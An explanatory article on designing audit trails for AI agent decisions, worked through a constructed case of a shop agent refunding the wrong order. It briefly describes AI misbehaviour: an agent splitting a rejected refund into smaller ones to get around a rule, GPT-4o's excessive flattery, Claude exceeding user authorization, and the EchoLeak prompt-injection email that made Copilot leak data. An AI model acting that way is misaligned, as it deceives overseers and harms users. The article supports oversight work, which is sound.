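# Audit trails for AI agent decisions: what to record and how to learn from it

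## What is an audit trail of an agent's decisions?

An audit trail of an AI agent's decisions is a lasting record of what the agent did, the data it acted on, the policy that applied and any human review. The term comes from accounting and computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events behind an operation, from start to result. For an agent, the operation might be a payment, a deleted file or an email to a customer, and the operator may later have to explain it to an auditor, a regulator or the customer.

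### From a tool call to a payment

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and takes actions as well as producing text, though definitions vary. Anthropic's study of Claude use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or calling outside services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are and the less a person specifies how to reach them. By this account, an image classifier has very little agency, and a bare language model is not yet an agent.

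The model inside an agent can only act by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as "pay refund" with an amount and an order number. The harness is the software that gives the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop driven by the operator's own code, in which the model emits a tool call, the code runs the operation, and the result goes into the next request to the model. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead, so the operator's record of those steps relies on Anthropic's report of what ran and what it returned.

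An operator can also check a tool call before it reaches the tool. The component that does this is called a *policy decision point*, a term from access control. NIST describes it as a mechanism that compares a request for a resource with the policy for that resource. For agents, the check applies to the action rather than the resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the check can stop an agent from moving money even if the agent has every right to read the data. The check can allow the action, deny it or escalate it, which means asking a person to decide.

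Consider a constructed case, a shop whose agent handles refunds.

1. A customer asks for a refund. The harness sends the message to the model, along with a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model calls the order lookup. The lookup returns another customer's order, and the harness adds that result to the conversation.
3. The model calls the refund tool for $450 on the wrong order. At this point the refund is only a proposal.
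4. The harness holds the call and asks the policy decision point. Policy R-12, version 3, requires a person's approval for any refund above $200, so the answer is to ask a person.
5. A reviewer reads a summary that leaves out the order number, and approves after nine seconds.
6. The harness passes the call to the payment gateway, which pays the $450. The result goes back to the model.

In this case, the money went out on the wrong order even though nobody broke R-12. The policy decision point gave the right answer, and a person did approve.

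The proposal, the permission and the payment are separate events, and a record of one does not prove the others. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a policy decision point that checks its policy version, reads counters of recent calls, looks up the tool, evaluates the rules, checks for approvals and stop flags, and stores a record before returning a decision. Shaw warns that even this record does not show that a call ran, because a call can receive permission and never execute. The agent's own account has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

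Once the shop learns of the mistake, it has at least these questions:

- What happened, and in what order?
- On what data did the agent act? The fact that it ran a lookup is little help without the order that came back.
- Under which rule did the refund go through? The shop needs the text of R-12 as it stood that day, which may differ from today's.
- Who approved it, and what did that person have on the screen?
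- Does it happen often?

The first four concern a single refund. For the last, the shop also needs records of its other refunds, in a form that allows comparison.

### Logs, monitors and audits

An audit trail must record enough for someone who was not there to reconstruct what happened. An ordinary log may not. NIST's definition of an *audit log* requires only a chronological record of system activities, and engineers typically choose what to log based on what helps them find faults. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database while the log records the call but not the query or the data it returned, so nobody can recover what the agent did. The shop would have the same problem if its harness had stored "order lookup: success".

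*Brain API* (2026) compares a purpose-built decision record with the ordinary log of an admission checker, a component that accepts or rejects one proposed object at a time. It uses six questions that an auditor might ask after the fact, including whether the system admitted a request, which capability served it and what else the system considered. The decision record contained the answers to all six on average, while the log contained the answers to two. The comparison somewhat favors the decision record, since two of the questions concern alternatives, which an admission checker never receives. It still shows how little an auditor can learn from a verdict alone.

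Unlike an audit trail, a live monitor watches the agent at work and can stop it, and Chan and colleagues point out that it need not store anything. They compare it to a message filter that deletes abusive text on the spot, whether or not anyone keeps the chats. Some cloud providers similarly check the use of their language models for abuse without keeping lasting logs. But a monitor catches only what somebody can recognise at that moment. The shop's refund looked ordinary at the time because the agent used a permitted tool, the amount was plausible and a human approved it. A check that compared the order's owner with the customer would have caught the mistake, but the shop may well have to go back over the mistake to discover that it needs such a check.

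An audit trail is part of the evidence examined in a formal audit. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts the audit method from financial assurance, where a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting an engagement. The claim "Our agent is safe" would fail that initial check. A claim that an auditor can test specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The shop could meet that standard by claiming that a person approved every refund above $200 in March, as R-12 version 3 requires, with the approval log and the gateway's payment list as evidence.

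The $450 refund would support that claim. A compliance audit tests whether the shop followed its rule, and it did. Whether the rule produces good refunds is a separate question, although much of the same evidence is relevant to it.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can tell whether the system followed its policy and, if it did not, who or what was to blame. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

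The practical difference is timing. The shop can decide the day after the refund that it wants accountability and start an audit then, but it must already have stored the result of the lookup. Nian and colleagues reconstructed some information without logs by planting statistical signals in agents' text that later reveal which agent wrote which passage. These signals must also be in place beforehand, and the method can't check a policy or repair an altered record.

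Nian and colleagues' main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is nearly true by definition. Their claim that today's systems fall short needs evidence, and the evidence they give is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which they treat as a sign of weak auditability rather than a measurement of it. The scanner came from their own research group, which has not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system. They have more direct evidence that systems can be made auditable without much delay. A prototype that intercepts each tool call, checks it and writes a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model's response commonly takes between one and thirty seconds.

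Auditability does not produce accountability by itself, since a shop can keep excellent records and never read them. The verdict that Nian and colleagues want from an audit is also narrower than what the shop wants to know. It assesses one action at a time, covering the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible and how well the evidence is protected, but not how often such actions happen.

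### Which decisions need a full record

A decision is consequential when it changes something outside the agent and either is hard to undo or affects a person's interests. The refund qualifies because money has left the shop and a customer who asked for nothing now has a refund against their order. The model's decision to reword a sentence it had drafted does not qualify.

Such decisions appear to be a small share of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic had Claude make these judgements one call at a time, without seeing the wider system. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to reverse. An agent whose only job is paying refunds would presumably have a far higher share of irreversible calls. "Irreversible" is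 also a narrower category than "consequential". The $450 refund is consequential even though the shop might, with effort, get the money back.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a log could record only actions above some level of significance. More detail makes a log more useful, but it also costs more to keep, takes more expertise to analyse and exposes more of people's lives. For example, the log of an agent that handles someone's errands is in effect a log of that person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, favours more detailed logs. Its companion report on agents recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

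Any simple cut-off can miss the step where a decision went wrong. In the refund case, a rule that recorded only significant actions would have skipped the lookup, where the error occurred, because the lookup changed nothing and anyone could easily repeat it. Nian and colleagues avoid this by choosing a broader unit, the policy-relevant action, which includes database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers between agents, but not the model's internal states.

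An operator can decide how much to record separately from how much review to require. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a system that logs every prompt, retrieval and tool call, but requires more human review as the stakes rise. A reversible lookup needs no approval, medium-impact steps need an analyst's countersignature, and severe or hard-to-reverse steps need approval from a named person with a recorded justification. The shop could reasonably keep a short entry for every step and a full decision record for each refund, with the lookup's result attached as the data behind the decision.

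### From ledgers to agents

ATIS's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications standards body, gives three older meanings of the term. An audit trail can be the set of records that a system generates in response to accounting operations, or a path through linked events that lets someone trace the transactions that changed a record. In the security sense, which the entry takes from a 1999 glossary, it is a chronological record of system activities that allows someone to reconstruct events. Such a record is only as reliable as its protection against tampering by whoever keeps it. Secure audit logs address this by giving each entry a mathematical fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, and Shaw traces them back at least to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey.

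One definition listed by NIST describes an audit trail as a record of who has accessed a system and what operations that user performed. This works well enough when the user is a person who can explain their decisions afterwards. But an agent chooses its own steps, and a list of its operations leaves out the information it used to choose them.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues assessed three measures that would show where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers that mark an agent's actions as its own, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and proposed that both the company running the agent and the providers of its tools could keep them. A tool provider, such as the payment gateway in the refund case, sees what happened to its own service, while the company sees the agent's behaviour as a whole.

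Chan and colleagues intended the logs for investigating incidents and for finding harms that no single incident reveals. They give the example of an agent that screens applicants, interviews them and makes the hiring decisions for years, whose bias might become visible only across many cases or many companies. They did not call for immediate adoption, largely because the logs could be used for surveillance and could concentrate power in the companies and governments that hold them.

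OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggested a more modest device, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes as an action ledger. This is a list of the agent's actions that users can check themselves without approving each step as it happens. By July 2026, the Consensus's companion report had included auditability among its ten principles for managing agents, and the EU's AI Act had made automatic event logging a requirement for high-risk systems, though that requirement does not yet apply.

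## What should the record of one decision contain?

Which fields a decision record needs depends on what people will later want to find out from it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes one record per decision with six parts:

- the chain of people and agents on whose authority the agent acted
- the decision, including any change the policy check made to the request
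- the policy clauses behind the decision
- a report from each layer that enforces it (network, identity, device and data) on whether it did so
- identifiers that link the record to others
- a cryptographic seal that exposes later changes.

The six parts cover authority well, but none of them records the data the agent acted on. In the refund case, the shop could fill in all six and still not learn that the order belonged to another customer.

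### Authority and links between records

The record should name the agent and its version, the person or account it acted for, and any intermediaries between them. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on. The add-on then calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log holds only the last call, an investigator can identify the agent that made it, but not the one that started the task. Tallam therefore stores the whole chain with the permissions at each link, and limits the agent's authority to the permissions that all the links share. If the shop's support manager may refund up to $1,000 and lets the agent refund up to $500, an auditor can see that the $450 refund was within both limits.

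Each record also needs identifiers that link it to the request before it and the calls after it. Zhao describes a hypothetical agent that emails documents under a rule that a person must approve each attachment first. For one email, the agent's log lacks the linking identifier, and a storage migration has destroyed the approval server's log for that hour. The remaining records don't show whether anyone gave approval, so the verdict is "undecidable". Tallam wants the identifiers to show which neighbouring records should exist, even if those records are lost. An auditor can then tell a missing record from an action that never happened.

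### The action and the data behind it

The record of an action needs the name of the tool and all of its arguments. Zhao found a gap in a draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A shop could meet that minimum by recording that its agent had asked for a refund, without recording the amount or order number.

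An operator can record the data an agent saw by storing a copy, a pointer to the source, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. A copy preserves what the agent read, but it puts personal data into the log. A pointer alone leads to whatever the database contains today. A hash can confirm that a document produced later is the one the agent read, but nobody can rebuild the document from it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, combines pointers to the patient's records with the time the system read them and a hash of the whole context. The shop needs only a few facts about the order (its number, owner, price and delivery date), so it can copy them. For a long medical history, pointers and a hash seem more sensible, provided that the hospital keeps old versions.

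*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) links each kind of recorded information to the causes it can reveal. It distinguishes system factors, such as training data and the code around the model, from contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent received. A third category, cognitive errors, covers visible flaws in how the agent handles its inputs, without assuming that it has a human-like mind. Outside information such as web pages can reveal contextual causes, and change logs can reveal system causes. The agent's written reasoning can provide evidence about all three, though it may not match what drove the action.

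EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what investigators miss without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data. Public advisories explained what happened but not why the assistant complied. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the change log for Microsoft's defences. They also recommend recording each tool's state before and after the agent uses it, along with any errors. For example, a support agent may give generic advice because a rate limit stopped it from reading a customer's order history. Without the error message, this looks like a failure of the model. They based these recommendations on analysis and existing practice in fields such as aviation, and did not test whether investigators with all this information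 find causes more reliably.

### Versions, rules and scores

The same request can produce a different decision after a change to the model, its instructions or a tool, so the record should identify the exact version of each. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. Investigators can only compare behaviour before and after an update if they know which version produced each response. To run the case again, they also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

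The record should also identify the policy version and give the result of every rule, including the rules that passed. The system that Shaw tested has a useful way to record rules it could not check. If the store of recent call counts is unavailable and the agent's role allows it to continue, the system marks the rules that need those counts as not evaluated instead of passed. In the refund case, a list of results would show that R-12 had sent the refund to a person and that no rule had compared the order's owner with the customer.

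Tallam argues that an auditor who has the authority chain, the action and the policy clauses can rerun the check and get the same decision. But the algorithm also takes the session's state as an input, such as whether the agent has already read confidential files, and the six-part record doesn't include it. If the shop had a daily limit on refunds, the auditor would also need the total refunded that day up to that moment, or enough linked records to calculate it.

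A confidence score is most useful when the record also shows how it changed. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a sample record of a system classifying a fault in a machine. The initial scores were 0.91 for the sensor and 0.84 for a mechanical linkage. A human reviewer rejected one of the arguments for the sensor and added that replacing it had not fixed the fault, after which the sensor's score fell to −1.02. The record keeps the scores from before and after the review, with a reason for each of the reviewer's steps. From the final scores alone, a reader could not tell that the system had initially favored the sensor.

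The operator should also record which threshold was in force and whether the case went to a person. It needs these records even for cases the agent handled alone, because without them it can't later work out what a different threshold would have done.

### Review, effect and outcome

When a person reviews a case, the shop should record who reviewed it, what was on the screen, when they opened the request and when they answered, and any reason they gave. An approval entry alone proves that someone approved, but not that they checked the case.

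The record should include a separate entry for the decision's effect. In tests where Shaw deliberately caused faults, the system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a pattern that can reduce uncertainty about effects by writing one entry before each call and another after it finishes or fails. If the second entry is missing, somebody has to look up what effect the call had.

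Even if the approval record and the gateway's record agree on the amount and the order, they may not prove which came first, because an approval written after the payment would match just as well. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) makes this point about records from separate organisations, where neither side sees both the decision and its effect. One remedy is for the approval step to create an unpredictable single-use code. The gateway requires this code before it pays, and stores it, so the payment can't have preceded the code. The code should also expire so that an agent can't use a very old approval.

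The shop often learns the outcome last, when a customer complains or an accountant finds a discrepancy. Since a sealed record can't change, Tallam puts corrections in new records that refer to the original. The shop can add outcomes the same way. It should leave the outcome blank when nobody has checked a refund, since a refund can be wrong even if nobody complains.

### Measuring whether a record is sufficient

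Nian and colleagues give operators a measurable way to decide what to record. They start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and derive five dimensions from it, each with two metrics.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage: share of policy-relevant steps that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded step. |
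| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Phase coverage: share of phases, such as a blocked attempt or an approval, that appear. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Decidability rate: share of policies for which the record allows a verdict. Detection latency: time from a violation to the moment the record reveals it. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of policy-relevant steps with the full chain of responsibility. Chain depth: average number of links recovered. |
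| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record. |

Suppose the shop's log has one entry each for the lookup, the refund call and the approval, and each entry needs three fields. The lookup entry has the tool's name but not the query or the result. The refund entry is complete. The approval entry has the reviewer and the time but not what was on the screen. Action coverage is 3 out of 3, or 100%, while record fidelity is the average of 1/3, 3/3 and 2/3, or 67%. A log can contain every action and still be of little use. But the fidelity score gives every necessary field the same weight, so a log missing any other three fields would also score 67%. The shop can't tell from the score whether it could find this particular mistake.

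The two lifecycle metrics differ in a similar way. A record that covers nine out of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand. Neither metric distinguishes a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

Under their formal definition, a run is auditable if its existence and sufficiency metrics all meet thresholds that the operator sets. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost don't affect whether a run is auditable, because a slow audit still counts. They don't say where to set the thresholds, so two operators could both call their systems auditable while keeping very different records.

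### What happens when one field is missing

The policies in this framework are structural, meaning that a program can check them from recorded fields. Each policy has a set of required fields and a set of steps whose records could help decide it. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if any required field is missing from the records of all those steps, because a verdict needs every required field. They admit that the result isn't deep, but it means that recording more events cannot make up for a field that the format leaves out.

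The refund case shows what this means in practice. Suppose that the shop had never recorded order numbers, whether in lookups, refund calls, reviews or payments. An auditor could still check R-12, because it needs only the amount, the approval and an identifier that connects them. The refund was above $200 and a person approved it, so the shop complied. But the auditor could no longer check any of these rules:

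- The order must belong to the customer who asked.
- The refund must not exceed what the customer paid for the order.
- The shop may refund an order only once.
- The customer must ask within 30 days of delivery.

The loss affects every refund the shop has made, including the correct ones. Because R-12 still gives a clean result, the shop might not notice until a customer complains.

A record can be inadequate even when the proposition's condition for an undecidable policy isn't met. If the shop restored the order number only to the lookup's record, the field would no longer be missing everywhere. The auditor would know which order the agent had looked up, but not which order it had refunded, and an agent may look up several. The shop can avoid this by making "order number of the refund" a separate required field and storing it with the refund call.

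### Evidence from existing systems

Nian and colleagues use three sets of experiments to argue that current systems are inadequate and that better ones are practical. Their scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The scanner classed 269 findings as critical, but put only 134 in its highest confidence tier. When they later scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with a newer version of the scanner, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices. The 617 findings are therefore weak evidence even about how secure the projects are.

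The experiment with the runtime check is more convincing. The prototype stores the tool's name, all arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision for each call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The prototype records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of authority behind it.

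The third set of experiments measured how much the hidden signals in agents' text reveal when there are no logs. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent and recovered most of the order of their contributions. Without any agent identifiers, its accuracy fell to 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so this result is unimpressive unless the measure is stricter than it sounds. The other methods' very low scores suggest that it is. Even so, knowing which agent wrote a passage would not recover the shop's lost order number.

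### Decisions that lead to no action

Most logs record actions, so they omit cases where an agent asks for permission and doesn't get it. B proposes recording each decision, whether or not an action follows. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not an agreed standard. According to the draft, denials are "the records most often needed and least often retained", though it gives no figures.

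Denials belong in the record because they can change the meaning of what comes next. Nian and colleagues describe a policy check that blocks an agent's first email. The agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log with only the second email can't show whether the agent fixed a problem or got around a rule. In a worse case, the shop's reviewer could reject the $450 refund and the agent could then make three refunds of $150. Each would be below the limit in R-12, and a list of payments would show three ordinary refunds. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) requires entries for rejected approvals, policy exceptions and privileged tool calls, while the need to record other events depends on risk.

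Retries need a shared identifier. If the payment gateway doesn't answer and the harness sends the refund again, two entries could mean one refund or two. The client software in Shaw's tests uses one key for all attempts at the same call, so a second attempt gets the stored decision instead of a new one. It doesn't retry if it sent the first request but got no answer in time, since the server may already have recorded a decision.

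An approval request that expires is easy to miss because nothing happens. Under the draft by B, the system would write an entry whenever it enters a state that somebody may later ask about, such as "waiting for approval". If no further entry follows, the last one remains a named party's claim that the request is still waiting, but it doesn't show that anyone is working on the request.

Deadlines have to suit the work as well. B's draft cites a measurement from a mailing list in which a deadline that was too short cut off about three quarters of long-running tasks. An auditor would have mistaken this normal work for violations. The draft therefore calls for deadlines to follow a rule chosen in advance, such as a multiple of the expected duration, so that others can check whether the deadline was reasonable.

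### Rejected alternatives and the choice of questions

When a system chooses among several options, the record should list the ones it rejected and the reasons. *Brain API* gives the example of a request for a regulatory report. One summarizing service had too low a trust level and another would have processed the data in the wrong region, so the system chose a third. If the log showed only the chosen service, an auditor could not tell whether a better option existed.

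This is also what its comparison of a decision record with an admission log mostly measures. The questions and results were as follows.

| Question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which capability served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
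| Can an auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The score of 6 to 2 depends heavily on this list of questions. The second, third and fifth apply only to a choice between options, which an admission checker never makes. Without them, the score would be 3 to 2. The sixth question is the fairest test, and the decision record passed it in all ten cases. But the test was to pick the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy, using the ranks and policy results in the record. Passing shows that the choice was consistent with those ranks and results, but an auditor would still have to check whether they were correct.

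The list also omits questions that an auditor could not have answered from the decision record. The prototype stored neither a snapshot of the context nor the steps of the plan it selected, and it mentioned policy versions only in error messages. These gaps didn't lower its score because none of the questions covered what information the system had used or what happened afterwards. With such a record of the shop's refund, an auditor could answer all six questions without noticing that the refund was for the wrong order.

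### Changes around the decision

Some of the events that explain a decision happen weeks earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording these events, from the choice of a model through testing and deployment to later changes. The trail includes technical events, such as a new prompt template, and three kinds of human decision. An approval might authorize a model for deployment, a waiver allows a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a statement that, for example, the testing was complete. Each has an owner, a reason, a scope and references to supporting documents.

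One paper describes a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model and prompt were live that day, which customers had access and who had approved the deployment. In many organisations, this information is spread across configuration files, test systems and emails. If all the records for a deployment shared an identifier in one log, an investigator could find them by filtering that log. An operator could also use the log to enforce rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

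The two kinds of record complement each other. Nian and colleagues point out that this trail follows the life of a model and has no place for an agent's tool calls, retries or handovers. A complete record of the refund can show that the agent used version 2.3 of the lookup tool, but not that the shop had installed it two days earlier. The recent installation would be an obvious reason to suspect the new version, but it wouldn't prove that the tool was at fault. Ojewale and colleagues say that a trail establishes the order of events, not their cause. They built a small working prototype to show that such logging is feasible, and leave it to future research to find out whether auditors and developers would use it.

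### The refund record in full

The record below contains each of these parts for the $450 refund, with invented names and numbers. No single entry looks wrong, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the customer who asked for the refund with the owner of the order.

| Part | Entry | What someone can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision D-8841 in conversation S-3020, 12 March 2026, 14:06:31 | Which other entries belong to this refund |
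| Requester | Customer C-118, signed in | Who asked |
| Authority | Support manager (up to $1,000), then refund agent 1.8 (up to $500) | Whether the agent had the right to pay this amount |
| Action | Refund $450 on order 5512 | Exactly what the agent proposed |
| Data seen | Customer's message, asking for a refund on their last order. Lookup at 14:06:24 for the latest order under "Martin". Result: order 5512, owner C-362, price $450, delivered 3 March | What the agent acted on, and that the order belonged to somebody else |
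| Versions | Exact model version and settings, prompt 14, lookup tool 2.3, refund tool 1.1 | Whether other refunds used the same setup |
| Policy | R-12 version 3, with its text: above $200, ask a person. R-07 version 1, one refund per order: passed | Which rules applied, and that none compared owner and requester |
| Score and route | Confidence 0.94. Escalated because of the amount | Why a person saw the case, and how misleading the score was |
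| Other attempts | No denials, retries or expired requests. No alternatives proposed | Whether the agent had tried something else first |
| Review | Reviewer E-07 opened the request at 14:06:33 and approved at 14:06:42, giving no reason. Screen: amount, reason for return, customer's name | How long the reviewer took, and that the order number was not on the screen |
| Effect | Call sent at 14:06:43 with key K-8841. Gateway paid $450 on order 5512 at 14:06:45, reference G-55190 | Whether the money left, and where to find the gateway's own record |
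| Outcome | Added 19 March: C-118 reports that no refund arrived. Shop confirms the wrong order | That the decision was wrong, and when the shop found out |
| Earlier changes | Support manager approved the agent for refunds on 2 February. R-12 version 3 in force since 1 March. Lookup tool 2.3 installed on 10 March. No waivers | What had changed recently, and who had allowed it |
| Seal | Hash of this entry and the one before it, with a signature. The outcome has its own seal | Whether anyone has altered the entry since |

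## What does a record of human review show?

Many audit trails reduce a human review to one line, such as "approved by J. Smith", which doesn't show whether Smith had any chance of spotting a mistake. The same line can record a formal sign-off or a review in which Smith questioned the evidence. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications that use language models, calls the first ceremonial review and the second substantive review.

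### The fields of a review record

A review record needs to include the exact action and its arguments, the verdict, and any edit to the proposal. It also needs the reviewer's name, the screen they saw, the times, and any reason they gave.

The record should include what the reviewer saw, because it affects the verdict. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the agent may send an auditor only summary totals, but it asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows. The volunteers were in four groups, and each group saw a different screen.

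| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and approved slightly fewer harmless ones. It is less certain that stating the consequence helped. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence stated than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The percentages would probably differ in a shop, where far fewer than half of the requests are wrong. But the results suggest that an auditor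 can't judge an approval without knowing which screen the reviewer saw. The shop could store the version of the screen's layout and the values shown on it.

The record should also tie the approval to one exact action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a command to run a script also approves whatever code the script contains. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking the tool, file and recipient from a trusted recorder, not from the agent's description, and repeating the check if the arguments change after the review. The shop could store a hash of the arguments with the approval and refuse any call that doesn't match it. Even then, the approval authorizes the payment only if the payment could not go ahead without it.

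A reviewer's verdict needs more options than yes and no. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a refund case in which a reviewer rewrites the agent's message, changes the amount and gives "goodwill adjustment" as the reason. Systems that save only the final text lose the agent's original proposal and the evidence that the reviewer disagreed with it. Under this draft protocol, the system stores the difference between the proposal and the result, along with the reason. It also distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from one who never answers.

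A reason is most useful when the reviewer has to check something to give it. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box, and suggests asking about the evidence instead. The shop could ask, "Who placed the order you are refunding?" It should ask before approvals as well as rejections, since the wrong approvals are the ones it will later have to explain.

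### The nine-second approval

Reviewer E-07 approved the $450 refund after nine seconds and gave no reason. People often decide this quickly, though it can look careless. In one experiment, participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

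The content of the screen matters more than the time E-07 spent on it. The only clue to the order's owner was the name "Martin", which fitted both customers, so E-07 could have studied the screen for ten minutes without finding the mistake. E-07 might have been able to open the order from that screen, so the record should include any links it offered and whether the reviewer used them. If there were no links, most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen. If the record had contained only "approved by E-07", the shop would probably have blamed E-07.

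### What a high approval rate can mean

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Very good and very bad reviewing could both produce this rate. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the harmful requests.

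Anthropic thinks that most of the requests are safe and that many users approve them by reflex. As evidence of reflex, it notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That comparison is suggestive at best, because even a safe plan gives users more to disagree with, such as its design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

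The 97% also excludes actions that users were never asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. An operator that calculates an approval rate from its own records should also report how many actions ran without a prompt.

### Comparing manual review with automatic mode

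Anthropic tested attention more directly through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode, in which a model called a classifier judges each action and allows or blocks it.

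The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also got worse as they reviewed more prompts, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

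This is strong evidence that people overlook dangerous requests among routine ones, but weaker evidence of how often they do so at work, because the testers were not risking projects of their own. The experiment also measured only missed dangers, and a classifier can score well on those by blocking too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

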